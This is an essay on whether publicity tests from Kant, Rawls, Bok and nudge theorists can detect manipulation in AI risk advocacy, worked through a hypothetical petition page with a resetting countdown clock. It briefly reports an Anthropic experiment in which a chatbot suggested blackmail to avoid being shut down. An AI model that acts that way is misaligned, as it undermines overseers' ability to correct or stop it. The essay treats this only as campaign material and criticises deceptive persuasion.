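# Publicity Tests for Manipulation in AI Risk Advocacy

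## What does a publicity test ask of a warning about AI?

To apply a publicity test to a persuasive technique, people ask whether it would still work, and whether its user would still use it, if the audience knew exactly how it operated. People ask advertisers, salespeople and political candidates such questions when they suspect manipulation. Those who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe now face the same suspicion. AI risk advocacy is the public effort to persuade people of that danger and prompt action on it.

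### Who gives the warnings, and how

A handful of nonprofits issue many of the public warnings about AI. ControlAI, in Britain, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, pays for advertising and videos. PauseAI organises volunteers in more than 15 countries, and says in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it has run on about $600,000 since it began in 2023. Warnings also come from inside AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's lead for alignment science (research on making AI systems act as intended) agreed that AI could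 kill humanity, and put the odds of that in the next decade at over 10%.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the movement's wealthy donors focused on elite institutions for about ten years, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants. The movement turned to a mass audience only recently. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while a single video that it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. Legislators are the other main audience. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. Journalists carry the message between the public and legislators, sometimes very fast. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, and by Wednesday afternoon Senator Chris Murphy was describing the AI companies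 as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first".

The tactics differ a good deal in how much reasoning they invite:

- Arguments: the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lays out how superintelligent AI could eradicate humans.
- Fear: Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die."
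- Stories: Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, moved from AI news to narrative videos about AI takeover, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".
- Expert statements: the headline on the front page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* is "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war".
- Slogans: "Protect What's Human" is the name of an FLI campaign that could spend up to $8 million, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.
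- Campaigns on narrower issues: FLI launched "Protect What's Human" with talk of lost jobs and of chatbots' influence on children, and left extinction aside.
- Demonstrations: these are tests in which an AI system does something alarming. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, then reached 10 million views after Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper.
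- Polls: FLI announced a call by scientists, faith leaders and others to prohibit superintelligence together with a poll in which Americans opposed it.
- Protest: PauseAI has demonstrated at the European Parliament in Brussels, and it asks supporters to sign petitions and email policymakers.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion, manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and letting them weigh those reasons. A colleague who shows you the train timetable to convince you to leave the office at five is doing only this. Rational persuasion can also include appeals to emotion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how its chatbot should behave, counts appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant" among the legitimate ways of changing a belief, along with evidence and argument.

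Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of an airline ticket on sale for "just $199" when compulsory fees bring the total to $299. The seller has deceived the buyer, perhaps without saying anything false. Coercion is the threat or use of force, as when a thief says "your money or your life". A threat works only if the victim understands it, so openness alone cannot make a technique acceptable, and a publicity test is useful only once force and threats have been ruled out.

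Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. In one of Sunstein's cases, a father who wants his adult child to visit mentions the years he spent raising the child, which were not always fun for him, and adds that he may not live much longer. Most people would call this a guilt trip, even though everything he says may be true and he threatens nobody.

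Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough families. Some theorists think that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, typically because the target does not notice the influence or does not understand its purpose. Others treat manipulation as trickery that gives the target a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or some other faulty state of mind. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a child nags a parent for an ice cream. Each family has trouble with cases that fit another. The child's nagging is not covert, and Iago manipulates Othello by making him falsely suspicious, without pressure. Some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover all the cases, Sunstein doubts that a single one will, and no definition is generally accepted.

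People disagree about whether political warnings that appeal to fear are manipulative. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign broadcast the "Daisy" advertisement, which shows a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuates that Johnson's opponent was likely to start a nuclear war. Commentators often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation, but Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. A video about AI causing human extinction raises the same difficulty.

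### The two conditions, and a clock that resets

The publicity test, which has a long history and several versions, replaces the search for a definition of manipulation with two conditions. A technique meets the effectiveness condition if it still works on people who know how it works. It meets the willingness condition if its user would still use it when everyone knew how it worked. An experimenter can measure effectiveness from the audience's reactions, but willingness depends on what the campaigner would do, which the campaigner may not know or may not admit.

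Both conditions involve telling the audience what the technique is, who is using it and why, and what effect the user wants it to have.

In a hypothetical case, a campaign group runs a petition page calling for a ban on superintelligence. A clock above the signature box counts down under the words "closes tonight". At midnight the clock resets to 24 hours, because the petition has no closing date. Another group runs an identical page, but a parliamentary committee will stop accepting signatures for that petition at midnight.

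Invented numbers can also illustrate the effectiveness condition. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 visitors would sign the petition if the page had no clock and 80 sign when it has one, so the clock adds 30 signatures. Now the group adds a disclosure under the resetting clock: "This clock restarts every night, and the petition stays open. We show it because people sign more readily when they think time is short." A visitor who reads this loses the only reason the clock gave for signing tonight. Perhaps 52 people would still sign, so the clock would add only 2 signatures instead of 30.

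With the true deadline, an honest disclosure would read, "The committee stops accepting signatures at midnight. We show the clock because people sign more readily when they can see that time is short." A few visitors may resent the second sentence, but the deadline is still midnight. If 77 signed, 27 of the 30 signatures gained from the clock would remain. Real results could be less clear, because a ticking clock might hurry even people who know it is a prop. The resetting clock would then do better on this condition than we would like.

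The group with the resetting clock would probably be unwilling to keep it up if every visitor, reporter and legislator knew that it restarted. The clock would bring in almost nothing, and opponents could share screenshots of it. The group with the true deadline would gladly link to the committee's rules, since a visitor who checks them finds more reason to sign tonight. The resetting clock fails the test because the urgency it creates depends on visitors not knowing about the reset. Urgency alone does not fail the test, since both pages create it.

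Some shopping websites use such clocks. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) examined about 11,000 shopping websites and found 393 countdown timers on 361 of them. On at least two of these sites, the offer was still valid after the timer had run out. Other timers restarted whenever the shopper reloaded the page, according to the University of Chicago's account of the study. A screenshot in Deceptive Design's *Chapter 15* shows a ready-made timer tool that repeats the countdown by default. Political campaigns use comparable tactics. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* drew on more than 300,000 emails from the 2020 US election cycle and found that some degree of deception or clickbait was the norm.

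In *The Time is Ticking* (2023), 245 participants did a simulated shopping task in which they saw no offer, a plain discount, or a discount with a deceptive timer. Participants described the deceptive timer as manipulative, immoral and unethical, which agrees with the verdict on the petition page. But the discount made people favour the product with or without the timer, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a fake clock would bring in as many as 30 extra signatures.

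The petition is an easy case, though, because "closes tonight" is false and an ordinary rule against deception would already forbid it. The publicity test is worth adding only if it helps judge techniques that involve no falsehood, such as a frightening video that is accurate in every detail, or the choice of "murder" over "blackmail" for a title when the research paper supports both words.

### Why advocates and critics both want such a standard

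Critics of AI risk advocacy make different complaints. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, argued in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI in a $1 billion plot, as Fortune (2025) reported. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues nearly the opposite in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, saying that talk of extinction helps to sell AI by advertising its power. Coxon had insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio answers that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be advertising. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives' talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

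Such complaints are hard to settle by asking how dangerous AI is, because the danger is itself in dispute. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Five months later, Anthropic's alignment-science lead estimated the danger at over 10%. Those who equate manipulation with trickery tend to think that fear is manipulative when it does not suit the situation. On that view, whether fear of extinction is manipulative depends on the odds of extinction. An advocate who puts the odds at 10% and a critic who puts them near zero can therefore both be consistent while disagreeing about the same video, and they will keep disagreeing until one of them changes the forecast.

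The publicity test lets advocates and critics make progress even while their forecasts stay as far apart as before. Together they can find out whether signatures drop after disclosure and whether a group is willing to publish its methods. Advocates can use the test to answer Sacks without starting from "but the danger is real", and to object to an ally's resetting clock when the ally pleads that human survival is at stake. Critics can use it to make a charge that advocates cannot dismiss by pointing to those same stakes. The test also applies to the critics' own side, including the super PACs (American political spending groups) that Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump have backed, and that call the advocates "doomers".

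Because of this neutrality, the test does not cover some complaints. Someone who wildly overestimates the danger can pass it if they would willingly explain every device they use to spread the alarm. Lennard's objection is about which harms get attention, and disclosing techniques would not answer it. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and a speaker who does not intend to sell AI has no sales technique to disclose.

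## Which version of the test should be applied to campaigners?

Philosophers first worked out publicity tests for rulers, and later writers adapted them to liars, civil servants and school cafeterias. The versions differ in who has to know what, and in whether anyone actually has to tell them, so a campaign can pass one and fail another.

### Kant's test for rulers

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that any action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will drop my allies when they become a burden". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the test applies only to the maxim, so the action and the actor's real motives may stay secret. For example, a government can hide where its weapons are and still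 act on a principle it could announce.

Kant thought that a maxim could fail if announcing it would defeat its purpose, or if announcing it would turn everyone against the person who holds it. The effectiveness condition resembles the first kind of failure. The willingness condition is closer to the second, because someone who expects an outcry will usually keep quiet.

In one of Kant's examples, a small state lies between two parts of a larger one, and the larger state considers whether it may annex its neighbour to join up its territory. If it announced the principle that it may, the small states would unite early, and rival powers would fight over the neighbour. The plan would fail, and Kant takes this as a sign that the principle is unjust.

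The example works only because the neighbours can fight back. A large state that knew nobody would intervene could announce the same principle without undermining its plans. Kant meets this difficulty when he discusses rebellion. He argues that a people cannot announce that it will overthrow its ruler whenever he becomes a tyrant, since nobody could then establish a state with a real head. The ruler, however, can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt, because his power is irresistible. The tyrant's principle therefore passes the test while the rebels' fails, although Kant grants that deposing a tyrant does him no injustice. The stronger a despot is, the more of his principles he can safely announce. Kant accepts this about powerful states and concludes that his formula is purely negative, meaning that failing it shows a maxim is wrong but passing it does not show that the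 maxim is right.

Some campaigners are in the ruler's position. A rich super PAC could tell legislators openly that it will spend millions against anyone who votes to regulate AI, or against anyone who votes not to.

Kant also proposed a positive formula, but left its explanation for another occasion. Under this formula, maxims that *need* publicity to succeed are in harmony with both politics and right. The petition with the true deadline comes close to meeting it, since the group wants every visitor to know when the committee stops accepting signatures. But the ruler's threat needs publicity too, so the positive formula would also justify threats. It is safer to leave this formula out of a test for campaigners.

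Kant calls his principle certain in the way an axiom is, and never explains why self-defeat should be a sign of injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher David Luban suggests in *The Publicity Principle* (1996) that self-defeat counts against a maxim only if people have, at least in part, morally good grounds for frustrating it. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find an empty house. But the gangsters' reasons for leaving have no moral weight, so the failure is not evidence that the raid is unjust.

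Luban's suggestion makes the results of the petition example easier to interpret. Visitors who decline to sign after learning that the clock restarts every night have a good reason, because someone tried to mislead them. If some visitors to the honest page declined only because the notice made the page look cluttered, their lost signatures would not be evidence against the true deadline. So if fewer people sign after disclosure, someone still has to find out why.

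### Rawls, Bok, and Thaler and Sunstein

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. He traced the idea through Kurt Baier to Kant, as Hooker (2010) notes in *Publicity in morality*. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had held instead that secrecy can sometimes make an action right. Under Rawls's condition, a society's principles must not depend for their success on keeping some citizens ignorant. Everyone must know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on.

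That chain of knowledge matters to campaigners. If every visitor to the petition page privately suspected that the clock was a prop, the group could carry on, since nobody had said so aloud. Once everyone knows that everyone else knows, a reporter can raise it in an interview and the group has to answer. The willingness condition needs this fuller publicity, but the effectiveness condition usually needs only the person looking at the clock to know.

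Rawls was writing about the rules of whole societies. Sissela Bok, a moral philosopher, applied the idea of publicity to private life in her book *Lying* (1978). In Fullinwider's summary, *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, someone tempted to lie should first look for truthful alternatives and weigh the arguments, including the harm to the general practice of telling the truth. They should then consult friends and colleagues, and finally "persons of all allegiances", meaning people whose outlook and commitments differ from their own. For Bok, a lie is justified only if a reasonable public would accept the defence of it.

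Bok distrusts liars' judgement because they easily persuade themselves that their cause is good, while people who discover they have been lied to almost never agree. One of her cases is a headhunter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. The headhunter is proud of the method and has never imagined being its victim.

Campaigners who are unsure whether they would carry on in the open can use Bok's procedure and ask other people. Before choosing "murder" over "blackmail" for a title, a video maker could show both titles, with the passage from Anthropic's paper, to a few people who fear AI and a few who think talk of extinction is baseless. If the sceptics say the "murder" title is lurid but fair, their judgment is better evidence than the video maker's own clear conscience.

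*Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, applies the test to modern government. The book promotes changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards one option without forbidding any or making the others much more costly. Thaler and Sunstein would bar governments from any policy that officials would not be "able or willing" to defend publicly to their citizens. They argue that exposure of such a policy would embarrass the government and, more importantly, that adopting it fails to respect citizens and treats them as tools.

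Someone can be willing to defend an action in public without being able to justify it, and the reverse is also possible. A shameless official will defend anything, while a timid one may have an excellent defence but not dare to give it. A test of willingness alone would therefore pass the shameless official. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it satisfies the publicity principle, which fits Kant's view that passing the test does not prove an action just.

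### Announcing a technique and spotting it

Suppose a government wants to reduce obesity, and splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens 2008) uses this case to test Thaler and Sunstein's position. They object to subliminal images, even if the government announces them in advance, because the images are invisible and nobody can monitor them. Yet they approve of a school cafeteria that puts healthy food early in the line and at eye level, where students are more likely to take it, though students may not notice that influence either.

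Bovens explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. A government has *type* transparency if it announces that it uses a certain kind of technique, and *token* transparency if people can recognise each particular use. Officials can announce both nudges and subliminal images. But a student in the cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, while a viewer without special equipment cannot see the carrot-eaters.

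Bovens thinks the cafeteria need not put up a sign explaining why the fruit comes first, because techniques of this sort "work best in the dark" and a sign might spoil them. He requires only transparency in principle, meaning that a watchful person could work out what the arrangement is for and blow the whistle if the government oversteps its mandate. This protects the minority who never wanted the government to steer them. Permitting subliminal images would give the government unchecked power, since it could splice in advertisements for itself before the next election.

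Type transparency is of little use to a campaign's audience. A group could state on its website that it "uses stories and deadlines to encourage action", and a visitor to its petition page would still not know whether tonight's deadline was real.

Token transparency in principle is also too weak a standard for campaigners. A watchful visitor could expose the resetting clock by coming back after midnight, so the clock arguably meets Bovens's standard, but by then the visitor has signed. Students who use a cafeteria every day have many chances to notice how it works, but many people will see a petition page or a video only once.

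Hansen (2017) uses a stricter definition, counting a nudge as transparent only if the people it affects can infer from the intervention itself who is behind it, what that person intends and by what means. The clock fails this test because nobody can infer from a single visit that it restarts. Hansen adds that transparency depends on the audience's abilities. An adult who watches a lot of YouTube may see at once why a title contains the word "murder", but a twelve-year-old may not.

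### Four kinds of transparency and three kinds of fact

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish the different things people have meant by calling an influence transparent. They first divide the facts an audience might need to know into facts about the setting, the effect and the influencer. The table below applies this division to a cafeteria and to the resetting clock.

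| Kind of fact | Cafeteria | Resetting clock |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The healthy food is at eye level. | The clock restarts every night, and the petition stays open. |
| Effect | The position of the food may influence what diners choose. | People sign more readily when they think time is short. |
| Influencer | Someone put the food there, knowing this, so that diners would choose it. | The group put up the clock, knowing this, to collect signatures. |

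Techniques differ in which of these facts they hide. Diners can see where the fruit is, but they may not know that its position affects them or that anyone planned it. Many visitors to the petition page already know that deadlines hurry people, and can guess that the group wants signatures, but they don't know the fact about the setting, that the midnight deadline is meaningless. A campaign that tells people "we use the psychology of urgency" but omits the restart discloses the effect and the influencer but withholds the one fact that matters. A disclosure should therefore cover all three facts and describe the particular clock as well as clocks in general, although the verdict can depend on how specifically someone describes a tactic.

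De Marco and Douglas also distinguish four ways such facts can be transparent: the influencer reveals them, the influencer could reveal them, the audience grasps them, or the audience could grasp them.

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | The resetting clock | Place in the publicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The influencer is able or willing to defend the technique publicly, which would mean revealing the facts. | Fails: the group would rather not explain. | The willingness condition |
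| Actual disclosure | The influencer tells the public, or part of it, the facts. | Fails until the group puts up a notice. | A way to bring about awareness in an experiment |
| Hypothetical awareness | The audience could easily become aware of the facts. | Doubtful: a visitor has to come back after midnight. | Neither condition; close to Bovens's standard |
| Actual awareness | The audience is aware of the facts. | Holds only for visitors who have found out. | The effectiveness condition |

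The effectiveness condition depends on what the audience knows, and the willingness condition depends on what the campaigner would reveal, but neither requires a campaign to disclose anything.

The two conditions can therefore give different results. De Marco and Douglas point out that an influencer's willingness to explain a technique does not by itself inform the audience. Drew Spartz, who makes the Species videos, has spoken openly about why he tells stories. This is good evidence that he is willing to explain his technique, but a viewer may never have heard his explanation. Conversely, De Marco and Douglas cite a case from the philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby in which the target recognizes an influence that the influencer would never admit to.

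Some writers think that hypothetical disclosure is too weak even for governments. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom De Marco and Douglas quote, want officials to tell people about attempts to shape their choices, even where this makes the attempts less effective. Luban argues on the same side, for the practical reason that officials are most likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect the policies to face it. Both points have some force for campaigners. A group takes a risk when it explains its methods next to the clock, but not when it only says it would be happy to explain them.

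Actually disclosing a tactic does not guarantee that people know about it, though. If a notice sits in grey type below the signature box and 78 people per thousand still sign, the clock may still work when disclosed, or nobody may have read the notice. An experimenter who wants to test effectiveness has to check that people took in the notice.

### Private campaigners and unpopular causes

Governments can tax and imprison citizens, who cannot simply ignore them. Campaigners have no such power, and some have enemies who do. Clinger (2017), in *The Kantian Publicity Principle and the Transparency Presumption in Public Affairs*, applied Kant's principle to open-records laws, the disclosure of campaign donations, and the membership and donor lists of private organisations. He concludes that it works reasonably well for public officials but is a less useful guide to what private individuals do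 when they take part in public affairs. He argues that the principle relies on informed people rising up against injustice, but informed people also rise up against causes that are merely unpopular.

The Johnson Center, an institute that studies philanthropy, describes an American court case over the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The case affirmed donors' right to privacy because the NAACP's donors and members faced physical, economic and social dangers. Kant's test seems to give the wrong result here, since publishing their names would have brought fierce opposition, but the opponents would have been the ones acting unjustly.

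The reasons philosophers give for the test are also weaker outside government. Thaler and Sunstein's main reason, the respect a government owes to the people it governs, doesn't apply to a nonprofit, which governs no one. One argument for Rawls's condition is that citizens should be able to understand and endorse the constraints they live under, but a YouTube video doesn't impose any.

But many AI risk advocates are asking for constraints. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would bind everyone, including people who think the danger is imaginary. In his separate doctrine of public reason, Rawls held that citizens who press for laws should justify the use of political power with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. That doctrine limits the reasons people give and has little bearing on clocks or titles, but it shows that he gave some duties of openness to citizens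 as well as officials.

Other writers apply publicity directly to private conduct, as Bok does with her headhunter, who holds no public office. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret, and argues that publicity is a way of dealing with evil in a world that falls short of the ideal. On this reading, the political formula is one application of a duty that everyone has. Anthropic, a private company, included a similar rule for its chatbot in the constitution it published in January 2026. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is the willingness condition, but the word "probably" makes failing it a warning sign rather than conclusive proof.

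Clinger's worry is mostly about revealing names, whereas the publicity test is mostly about revealing methods. NAACP members were in danger if anyone learned who they were, but an account of how the organisation argued its case would not have identified them. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Anonymous by Design*, a defence of donor privacy from an advocacy group, cites "Publius" as a model of legitimate secrecy. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay used that pen name to urge Americans to ratify the Constitution, but they hid only their names and printed their arguments in full. A test for campaigners should likewise cover the technique, the effect the campaigner wants, and what sort of group is using it and why, but not the names of volunteers and small donors. It should cover names when the speaker's identity is part of what persuades people, as when they trust a message because it seems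 to come from someone independent.

The test can still be unfair to unpopular groups, even if they keep their members' names private. Suppose a small PauseAI chapter advises volunteers to begin conversations with a personal story about why they worry. The advice is harmless, but the chapter may not want to publish it, because opponents would quote it in an attack ad about "scripted" emotion. If the test requires willingness to face the actual public, hostile opponents included, the chapter fails for a reason unrelated to manipulation.

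Kant and Bok suggest a remedy. Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, although his examples rely on real ones, and Bok wants the agreement of a reasonable public. The willingness condition should therefore require campaigners to be willing to use a technique in front of people who may dislike the cause but would judge the technique fairly. The chapter passes that version, and the group with the resetting clock still fails it. The effectiveness condition has to use real people, since nobody can measure the reactions of imaginary ones. Asking why people drop away, as Luban does, sets aside mere hostility in that case.

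Not every campaigner can plead weakness. FLI's "Protect What's Human" campaign alone could spend more than ten times what PauseAI says it has run on since 2023. It is reasonable to expect a group with that much money to disclose its methods, while a volunteer chapter need only be willing to. Some well-funded campaigners may reply that the public would misunderstand an honest account of their methods. When officials say this, Luban answers that the public's ignorance justifies secrecy only if the officials are less ignorant, which depends on how they got their positions. Campaigners have a weaker claim than officials here, because they usually chose themselves or were chosen by their donors, while officials were at least elected or appointed.

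## Why would failing the test show that a tactic manipulates?

Kant never explained why a plan that publicity would ruin must be unjust. A critic who calls a campaigner manipulative because a tactic failed the test therefore has to explain why failure shows manipulation. The two ways of failing need separate explanations, because a technique's failure to work in the open is evidence about how it moved the audience, while the campaigner's readiness to drop it in the open is evidence about the campaigner.

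### Techniques that depend on ignorance

The argument for the effectiveness condition has four premises:

1. The tactic loses its effect on people who understand how it works.
2. If so, it worked on everyone else only because they did not understand it.
3. A tactic that works only because people do not understand it does not work by giving them reasons.
4. Anyone who influences people without giving them reasons, and without force or threats, is manipulating them.

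Whoever uses the tactic is therefore manipulating people. The resetting clock fits all four premises. Visitors who know the clock restarts stop hurrying, so the others hurry only because they don't know. The deadline isn't real, so it gives them no reason to sign tonight, and nobody has threatened them.

Several writers have defended similar views. The political theorist Alan Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, held that one person manipulates another only if the target does not know, or does not understand, how the manipulator is affecting their choices. Alan Strudler came closer to the effectiveness condition in *Deception Unraveled* (2005). He thought that someone manipulates a person if they change that person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

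Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They object to it because it takes away people's authorship of their decisions, even when those decisions are rational. You can take someone's attempt to sway you into account only if you know about it.

In an example from Susser and colleagues, a man who loves martinis plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues say that the friends manipulated him, even though he did what he thought best. If the friends had instead paraded fine martinis in front of him until he gave in, they would not have manipulated him, because he would have known what they were doing.

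Hidden influence can still meet the effectiveness condition, as in the case of the calorie articles. Suppose the friends confess: "We posted those because we knew you were planning to drink." The calorie counts are still accurate, and he may well stay sober. A campaign could influence a legislator in the same way by quietly getting accurate articles about AI in front of them. On the covert-influence account, then, failing the effectiveness condition is evidence of manipulation, but meeting it does not show that a tactic isn't manipulative.

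The account also needs a limit on how much the audience has to understand. Sunstein doubts that "hidden" can be defined well enough to be useful. If a government requires graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, he asks, must it also explain the psychological mechanism that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can guess that health officials want people to stop smoking and, roughly, that the warnings work through information, fear and disgust. An influence is hidden when reasonable assumptions like these are false, as they would be if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead.

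By this standard, a frightening video about AI does not need to explain the psychology of fear, because viewers can tell that its makers want to alarm them. But a visitor to the petition page falsely assumes that something ends when the countdown clock reaches midnight.

### Why a lost effect can mislead

Bovens gives an example that supports the second and third premises. People buying a new car often add an expensive radio, but they would never spend so much on it if the dealer could offer it only the next day. Bovens says they usually try to correct themselves once someone points this out. He concludes that they had been acting on a rule they could not endorse, since buying a car that day is no reason to want a radio.

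Bovens adds that the correction can go either way. Some people will refuse the radio, while others will remember how happy they were to buy it with the car and decide that it is worth the money on any day. This complicates the measurement. Suppose that 40 of every 100 customers take the radio with the car, but only 5 of 100 would come back for it the next day. The dealer explains the pattern to another 100 customers. Now 20 take the radio with the car, and the same 20 would have come back for it. The timing no longer affects what these customers do, so the irrational pattern has gone. Yet 20 is still 15 more than the 5 who would have bought the radio the next day without the explanation, so the dealer has kept 15 of the original 35 extra sales, or about 43%, because those 15 customers thought again and decided that they wanted a radio. An experimenter who looked only at the share of the effect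 retained might wrongly conclude that nearly half of the trick still worked.

Disclosure can also make people more likely to go along with a tactic. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them it chose this default because it tends to increase saving. Some employees may take the explanation as a recommendation from people who know more about pensions than they do, which gives them a new reason not to opt out. So a technique can seem to survive disclosure because the disclosure itself is persuasive.

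The opposite error is more worrying for campaigners. Minnesota once told its citizens that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping that the other 10% would follow. Susser and colleagues think this may have been manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because the purpose may have been hidden. Suppose the state had added, "We are telling you this because people who hear it tend to pay." Some people might have refused out of annoyance, although the fact that nearly everyone else pays is a fair reason to pay. Similarly, a viewer who learns that a video maker chose a story because stories grip people may dismiss every fact in the video, including the true ones. The second premise is false in such cases, because the message did not depend on ignorance. People turned against it for a poor reason after learning how it was made.

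The fourth premise is too broad. Some influence without reasons is innocent, such as dressing up for a job interview, and some is accidental. Suppose a volunteer illustrates a petition with a photograph of a child because it is the only picture she has. Without her knowledge, the photograph brings in extra signatures, but only from people who don't notice its effect on them. The photograph fails the effectiveness condition, but she hasn't manipulated anyone. Susser and colleagues accept this, since they count an influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden.

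### Jacob, Liliana and the unhealthy snacks

De Marco and Douglas argue against a simpler defense of the effectiveness condition, one that many people would give. On this defense, nobody can resist an influence they cannot notice, so disclosure protects people by giving them the chance to resist.

In their example, Giovanni, the head of a company, wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the cafeteria, so he secretly has them put at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and buys that. He has no idea that where the food is placed could affect anyone or that Giovanni planned it, and he may have had no easy way to find out. Yet he easily resists the influence.

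De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana to answer the objection that Jacob had nothing to resist, because the snacks never tempted him. Liliana is on a diet and is tempted, partly because of where the food is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on. Like Jacob, she knows nothing of Giovanni's plan.

Another objection is that people resist a nudge only if they mean to defy it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this kind of resistance has little moral importance. A nudge might be so weak that a shopper ignores it without trying and buys exactly what she would have bought anyway. The objection implies that if she could not easily have detected the nudge, there was something seriously wrong with it, which is hard to believe.

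If De Marco and Douglas are right, disclosure is not necessary to protect people, and the pension example suggests that it is not always sufficient either. A visitor who always waits a day before signing a petition is safe from the resetting clock, whether or not anyone tells her that it resets. We therefore cannot condemn campaigners who hide a technique simply on the grounds that people cannot resist hidden influences.

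But Jacob and Liliana resist because they already have firm plans about food. Few people have a comparable plan about superintelligence, and someone who has never thought about it has little basis for resisting a countdown or a frightening title. De Marco and Douglas also limit their argument to single nudges aimed at single people, and leave aside the further questions raised by policies that affect a whole population. Campaigners usually address thousands of people at once, and many of them are not like Jacob.

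Their argument weakens the effectiveness condition less, because that condition does not require disclosure and can be justified by something other than protection. The visitor who signs because of the resetting clock acts on a deadline that does not exist, which is a fault in how the group influenced her even if she could easily have closed the page.

### What a campaigner's reluctance suggests

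The argument for the willingness condition starts from the campaigner's expectations:

1. The campaigner would stop using the tactic if everyone knew how it worked.
2. The likeliest explanation is that they expect people to complain.
3. Campaigners know their own tactics well, so the complaint they expect is probably justified.
4. A justified complaint about a tactic for influencing people is a complaint about manipulation.

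Failing the test shows that a tactic manipulates only if the critic asks the right question. A group that has discovered which subject lines get its emails opened may refuse to publish the list because rival groups would copy it. It still passes the test, since it would go on using the same subject lines if everybody knew about them. Other campaigners would abandon a plan if it became known, but only because it needs surprise. Protesters who mean to unfurl a banner at a shareholders' meeting would give up if the company knew, because security guards would stop them at the door.

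The third premise is doubtful wherever the public is hostile, so the condition should refer to an audience that would judge the technique fairly. Some campaigners are also embarrassed by things nobody should mind. A volunteer, for example, may be ashamed to admit she tested twelve versions of a headline.

The fourth premise is false as it stands, because people can have a justified complaint about a tactic that doesn't manipulate them. Suppose a group buys phone numbers from a data broker and sends everyone on the list a calm, accurate message about AI. The group might well stop if the public knew where the numbers came from. The public would be right to object, but on grounds of privacy rather than manipulation. A group's reluctance to have its tactic made public can suggest that something is wrong with the tactic without showing what.

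### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

Henry Sidgwick's challenge goes deeper, because he thought secrecy could be part of what makes an act right. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that an act may be right if done more or less unnoticed, even though it would be wrong "in the face of the world". A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences, and one consequence of an open act is that other people copy it. A single undiscovered lie might do more good than harm, but the same lie might do a great deal of harm if it taught everyone that lying is acceptable.

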